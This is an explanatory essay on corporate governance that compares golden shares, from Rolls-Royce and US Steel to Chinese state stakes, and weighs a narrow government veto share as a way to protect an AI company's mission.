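Comsat dealt with this problem better than most companies. Its law required all its directors to be US citizens, according to the text published by JAXA, Japan's space agency. But Comsat didn't run the worldwide satellite system alone. *An Historical Analysis of the Relationship Between Comsat and Intelsat* (Shifflet, 1985) explains that it represented the United States in Intelsat, an international organization that provided the service. Comsat began with about 61 percent of the votes in Intelsat, and other countries objected to its dominance. In the early 1970s, 54 nations approved permanent arrangements,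 according to a tenth-anniversary history by COMSAT. These arrangements limited any one member to 40 percent of the votes.

Intelsat worked because a satellite link needs a ground station at both ends, which gave other countries bargaining power. An American AI company can release a model worldwide without their help, though they can restrict its sale, and they supply some of the chips and equipment it depends on. No comparable organization oversees frontier AI. Until one does, a government trustee at Anthropic or OpenAI could represent Americans, but people elsewhere would have to rely on the trustee's goodwill or on what their own governments could negotiate.

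## Could a government golden share protect the mission?

A golden share is a special share that usually pays no dividends but gives its holder a veto over certain decisions. A government could use that veto to stop a company from selling itself or rewriting its mission, even without a seat on the board.

The company's charter normally lists which decisions need consent, who must give it, and when the power ends. For example, a charter could forbid the company to move its headquarters abroad before 2035 without the Treasury's written consent, and declare any move made without it void. Some golden shares expire on a fixed date, while others last until the government gives them back.

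A veto can only block decisions. In the invented case of the virus warning, a veto over releases could have held the model back, but it couldn't have made the company run the extra tests properly or put more careful people in charge. Someone who chooses the directors can get both, but only by finding good directors and waiting for them to act.

Anthropic's Class T share is similar to a golden share, but it is privately held and mainly gives its holders the power to appoint directors. The "protective provisions" Anthropic described when it announced the Trust in 2023 only entitle the trustees to notice of certain major actions, though investors usually use that phrase for vetoes. In the charter in force before the listing, loops found that these actions included the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. The trustees would have heard about a takeover in advance and could have pressed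 their directors to oppose it, but they couldn't have vetoed it themselves. Their one clear veto was over the conversion of the Class T share. By contrast, the Founders Share at Thomson Reuters lets its trustees block a sale of the news business.

### Britain's special shares

British governments made the golden share popular in the 1980s, when they sold state companies to private investors and worried about who might buy them next. When the government sold Rolls-Royce, which makes aircraft engines and the reactors for the Royal Navy's submarines, in 1987, it kept one share with a face value of £1. Under the company's rules, no foreign shareholder can hold more than 15 percent, and the company can't change that rule or sell its nuclear business without the government's consent. The government holds a similar share in BAE Systems, the country's largest defense company, which has a similar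 limit on foreign shareholders.

These shares have probably deterred buyers, though bids that were never made are hard to count. When BAE tried to merge with the European aerospace group EADS in 2012, Britain's share in BAE gave British ministers a place in the negotiations. The deal collapsed because the British, French and German governments couldn't agree on terms, and most accounts mainly blamed German opposition.

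A government can also decline to use its veto, so a golden share protects a company only while the government still wants to protect it. The British government's special share in the carmaker Jaguar barred anyone from owning more than 15 percent of the company until the end of 1990. When Ford wanted to buy Jaguar in 1989, ministers waived the limit more than a year early. They may well have been right, since Jaguar was short of money.

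The Rolls-Royce share did not affect how the company behaved. In January 2017 Rolls-Royce agreed to pay £671 million to British, American and Brazilian authorities over bribes its people had paid to win business in several countries. Some of the conduct dated to 1989, two years after the government took its share. The veto covered who could own the company and what it could sell, so it could not be used to stop the bribery.

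### What the European court would accept

A golden share discourages investors from other countries, and EU law protects the free movement of capital, so the European Court of Justice had to decide how much power a government could keep. It ruled on three countries' arrangements on June 4, 2002. The French and Belgian cases are the most useful to compare, because both governments wanted to secure energy supplies but only Belgium won.

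*Commission v France* concerned a golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. Investors needed a minister's approval before their holdings passed a tenth, a fifth or a third of the company, and the minister could block the sale of some important subsidiaries. The court accepted that a country may protect its oil supply in a crisis, but it struck down these powers because the law didn't specify the grounds for refusal, so investors couldn't predict the minister's decision.

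In *Commission v Belgium*, the shares were in two companies that ran gas pipelines and storage. The court upheld them for several reasons:

- The companies could act without prior approval, and the minister had to take the initiative to object.
- The minister had to meet strict deadlines.
- The power covered only certain strategic assets, such as the pipelines, and the minister could use it only if the country's energy policy was at risk.
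- The minister had to give formal reasons, which a court could review.

Britain also lost a case in 2003, over its golden share in the airport operator BAA. It argued that the restrictions were ordinary company rules that any private business could adopt. The court disagreed, so a state veto was open to review even when it was written into a company's articles. Britain gave up the share, and a group led by the Spanish company Ferrovial bought BAA in 2006. Britain kept its golden shares in defense companies, partly because the EU treaties make an exception for essential security interests.

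None of this binds an American government, but the Belgian conditions are still a good checklist because they would also make it harder for an official to use a veto beyond its intended purpose.

### The US Steel share, clause by clause

American governments had rarely used golden shares before 2025. Japan's Nippon Steel agreed in December 2023 to buy U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion, but President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025 on national security grounds. President Trump allowed the purchase that June, on condition that the companies sign a security agreement (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025, *Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*). Nippon promised to invest about $11 billion by 2028, and U.S. Steel gave the government a golden share. David Plotinsky, a lawyer who once led the Justice Department's reviews of foreign investment, told S&P Global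 that it wasn't normal for the government to get shares in companies it reviews.

Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the vetoes from the June 2025 charter. U.S. Steel needs written consent for ten kinds of decision.

| Decision | Limits and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Changing the charter | Changes that the security agreement provides for are exempt |
| Changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or incorporating outside the US | None |
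| Reducing or delaying the promised investments | Depends on the company getting its permits quickly |
| Closing, idling or selling a plant | Until June 2027 for Granite City and June 2035 for the others; temporary idling and emergencies are exempt |
| Going against the Treasury and Commerce departments' recommendations on trade cases | None |
| Buying an American business that competes with the company or its suppliers | Only material purchases |
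| Selling steel at an average price more than 15 percent below a market index | Measured over six months |
| Taking direct financial aid from the Japanese government | Loans on commercial terms and research aid in Japan are exempt |
| Cutting employees' base salaries | Until June 2030 |
| Changing how it sources raw materials and steel in the US | Only material changes; those meant to benefit the company, its operations or its customers are exempt |

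Some of these clauses are precise enough that anyone can check them, such as whether a plant has closed before 2035 or whether prices have fallen 15 percent below an index. The sourcing clause is much looser, since managers can say that almost any change is meant to benefit the company. The salary clause only prevents cuts, so Trump couldn't use it to block a raise, although Techdirt complains that the list gives him control over executive pay.

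The bigger weakness is that the quoted article lets the holder veto decisions without setting grounds for refusing consent, a deadline for answering or a duty to give reasons. Belgium would probably have lost its 2002 golden share case if its minister had held these powers.

The share also lets the government appoint and remove one director, who is supposed to be independent. In Trump (2025), *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, the president gave the seat to David Shapiro, a lawyer at the Commerce Department. The president also let William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, exercise the share's vetoes for him. Both appointments end when the men leave the government, unless Trump decides otherwise, so Shapiro isn't independent of the president even if he is independent of U.S. Steel.

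The charter names Trump personally. While he is president, he or someone he designates must give consent. Under any other president, the Treasury and Commerce departments give it. The White House told Spotlight PA (2025) that the share belonged to whoever was president, which doesn't match the charter's wording. The difference may matter less than it seems, because future presidents will choose the heads of both departments and can dismiss them.

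### Granite City

The share's first reported use came within three months. In September 2025, U.S. Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois but promised to keep paying the roughly 800 workers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that Trump would use his veto, according to WTTW's *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision to Stop Processing* (2025), an Associated Press story. On September 19, the company reversed its decision and said it would supply the plant with slabs indefinitely. It declined to discuss the White House's account.

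The government therefore seems to have got its way with a threat, without formally refusing consent. A threat is quick and takes little effort. It also leaves no written decision for anyone to challenge, and nobody had to settle whether the company's plan counted as a temporary idling of the plant, which the charter allows.

Granite City's remaining blast furnaces had stopped before the government got its golden share, and a veto couldn't restart them. In December 2025, U.S. Steel (2025) announced that it would restart one because of customer demand. It hired 400 people to support the work, Manufacturing Dive reports. Lutnick's call may plausibly have kept the plant going until demand recovered, but the company might have restarted the furnace anyway. The plant's protection ends in June 2027, and the company will then be free to close it.

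The United Steelworkers union had opposed the arrangement because it feared that Nippon would move work to non-union plants in the US. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a republished Bloomberg Law article, points out that the share doesn't prevent this. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, says in the article that the veto still strengthened the union's bargaining position, because its members started the 2026 contract talks with some job protections they would normally have had to bargain for. He also called it a wild card under a president who doesn't define himself by support for unions. In November the union and US Steel reached a tentative contract that includes $4.5 billion of investment at unionized sites, according to WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026). The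 union had to negotiate for that investment itself because the government's vetoes don't distinguish between union and non-union plants.

### One percent of a Chinese internet company

The Chinese government uses very small stakes to appoint a director and get a say over content. State-backed investors buy about 1 percent of a subsidiary that holds a company's Chinese licenses, rather than of the parent company that foreigners invest in. In 2020, one such investor paid about 10.7 million yuan ($1.5 million) for 1 percent of a subsidiary of the social network Weibo. It could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and veto some content decisions.

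A similar investor bought 1 percent of a subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, in 2021 and gave the board seat to an official with a background in internet regulation. The Financial Times later reported that the subsidiary's rules let him help decide strategy, investments and senior managers' pay, and help control what its Chinese platforms publish. According to Techdirt, TikTok has suggested that the arrangement concerns only Douyin, its Chinese sister app. State investors took a stake in a subsidiary of the shopping company Alibaba in 2023.

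Outsiders know these formal rights much better than their effects. It is hard to attribute a deleted post or a manager's firing to a 1 percent share, because Chinese officials already had other ways to give orders. In 2018, three years before the state bought into ByteDance's subsidiary, regulators made the company close a popular joke app. ByteDance's founder apologized publicly and promised to hire thousands more content reviewers. China's rules for AI chatbots also restrict political content whether or not the state owns a share. The director probably gives officials earlier information and a less public way to intervene.

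American politicians used to treat golden shares as a threat. Months before the U.S. Steel deal, Senator Lindsey Graham promised a bill to remove companies with a Chinese golden share from American stock exchanges, according to Techdirt. An important difference between the two systems is that American companies can sue their government and sometimes win, but a veto with no stated grounds would be risky in either country.

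### Owning shares is different from having a veto

In August 2025 the US government took a stake of just under 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. The $8.9 billion deal made the government Intel's largest shareholder, Fortune (2025) reported. The government got no board seat or special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy more shares cheaply if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip factories. The warrant makes such a sale more expensive for Intel's other shareholders, but doesn't let the government forbid it.

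The government has a large financial stake in Intel but little control over what the company does. It can block a plant closure at U.S. Steel despite having almost no financial stake there. Proposals for AI companies often don't distinguish a financial stake from control. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) separates ways of sharing AI's profits from ways of strengthening public oversight.

On June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). OpenAI supported a public wealth fund to which it would donate shares, while Anthropic stayed out of the plan. By July, Sam Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report described in Moon's *OpenAI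 reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). Sanders's bill would take ten times as much. Wu explains that it would cover chipmakers as well as AI developers and pay every American an annual sum. Unlike the Intel deal, it would also put public directors on the companies' boards.

A 5 percent stake would give the government little control over Anthropic. Amazon's and Google's stock has no general vote, so if the government held voting Class A shares, its 5 percent of the company would be roughly 7 percent of the remaining stock. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the general vote, which would leave the government with about 3.5 percent of it. The government would have no say over the Trust's directors.

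A financial stake could still make a government less cautious about safety, because a regulator who delayed a model would reduce the value of the public's own investment. At the $1.5 trillion valuation reported before the listing, 5 percent of Anthropic would be worth $75 billion.

Some critics reject both public control and public ownership. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for political control in the name of safety, jobs or sharing wealth. That is a fair warning about a public fund that owns half the industry, but it has less force against a temporary veto over three decisions.

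A broad veto would be dangerous, though. U.S. Steel can't amend its charter without Trump's consent, and Anthropic had to amend its charter before it could list its shares in November 2026. Under the same rule, the president could have held up Anthropic's share sale without giving a reason, while his administration was fighting the company in court.

### A narrow share for an AI company

A safer version would combine U.S. Steel's precise triggers with Belgium's limits on the minister. Here the holder is Delaware's attorney general, whom voters elect and the president can't dismiss, and who already supervises the OpenAI Foundation. The company would write these terms into its charter:

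1. **The share.** The attorney general holds one share, which carries no dividends, no right to appoint directors and no right to sell it.
2. **The triggers.** The company must give notice before it does any of three things: sells control of itself or transfers its most capable models to another owner; changes its mission, its status as a public benefit corporation or its state of incorporation; or reduces the power of the Trust or the Foundation to choose directors.
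3. **The deadline.** The attorney general has 30 days to object, and can take 30 more by asking for information. Silence counts as consent.
4. **The grounds.** The only permitted objection is that the change would make the company substantially less likely to pursue its mission. Prices, jobs, government contracts and the political content of a model's answers don't count.
5. **The reasons.** The attorney general publishes written reasons, leaving out only security and trade secrets.
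6. **The court.** The company or its trustees have 14 days to appeal to the Court of Chancery, which rules within 60 days.
7. **The end.** The share expires after ten years unless the trustees and the shareholders both vote to renew it.

Even a disputed decision would take at most 134 days, which is slow for a business deal but no slower than many merger reviews. The legislature would have to set the court's deadline, because a company can't tell a judge when to rule.

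Delaware's attorney general could hold the golden share, but might hesitate to offend a company worth more than a trillion dollars because the state depends on incorporation fees. Few of the state's lawyers know much about AI, and voters in one small state would be choosing the person who decides for everyone else. A federal holder would have more expertise, but the president could probably control how that person used the veto.

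### A sale, a new mission and an unsafe release

Suppose a large chip supplier offers to buy Anthropic, and nobody inside the company objects because the founders and the Trust's directors all like the price. Under the draft, the attorney general could ask what would happen to the Trust and refuse consent if the buyer planned to abolish it. The buyer would probably offer to keep it. Golden shares work best in cases like this, because a sale is a single public event that can wait a few months.

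But a rival can take over much of an AI company without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection, another AI developer and public benefit corporation, and agreed to pay it about $650 million, mostly to license its models. The draft would cover a transfer of the models, but not the employees' decision to leave. It also wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's staff from moving to Microsoft in November 2023, as they threatened to do. If a company were about to run out of money, the attorney general might have to choose between accepting a bad buyer and letting the company go bankrupt.

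The draft works well if a company tries to delete its public benefit from its charter, because the attorney general could refuse even if the founders and the board agreed. It would also have applied when Anthropic replaced the "improvement of humanity" with humanity's long-term benefit, though an attorney general would probably have allowed that change.

A golden share that let the attorney general veto charter changes might not have applied when OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission on its tax return. Lawyers could extend the veto to every official statement of the mission, but the attorney general still couldn't use it to stop a company from halving its safety budget while keeping the wording intact.

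In the invented case, the directors release the model without the two extra months of testing that the safety team requested. The company's owners, its mission and the trustees' powers all stay the same, so no trigger applies. The attorney general receives no notice and may not know about the safety team's request.

If releases were added to the list, the attorney general would need people who could judge a test for dangerous biological knowledge within 30 days, several times a year, for every company with such a share. Because silence counts as consent, an understaffed office would approve nearly everything, and the company could tell the public that the state had raised no objection. If silence counted as refusal instead, one official could keep any model off the market by doing nothing. A court would also struggle to review the decision, since "less likely to pursue its mission" is a much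 vaguer standard for a model than for a sale.

The veto might work if it applied only when an independent evaluator had found in writing that a model seriously helps people make a weapon that could kill thousands, and the company still wanted to release the model. The attorney general and the court would then have a specific finding to examine. But a legislature that could define the danger that clearly could forbid such releases at every company, including those that never agreed to issue a golden share.
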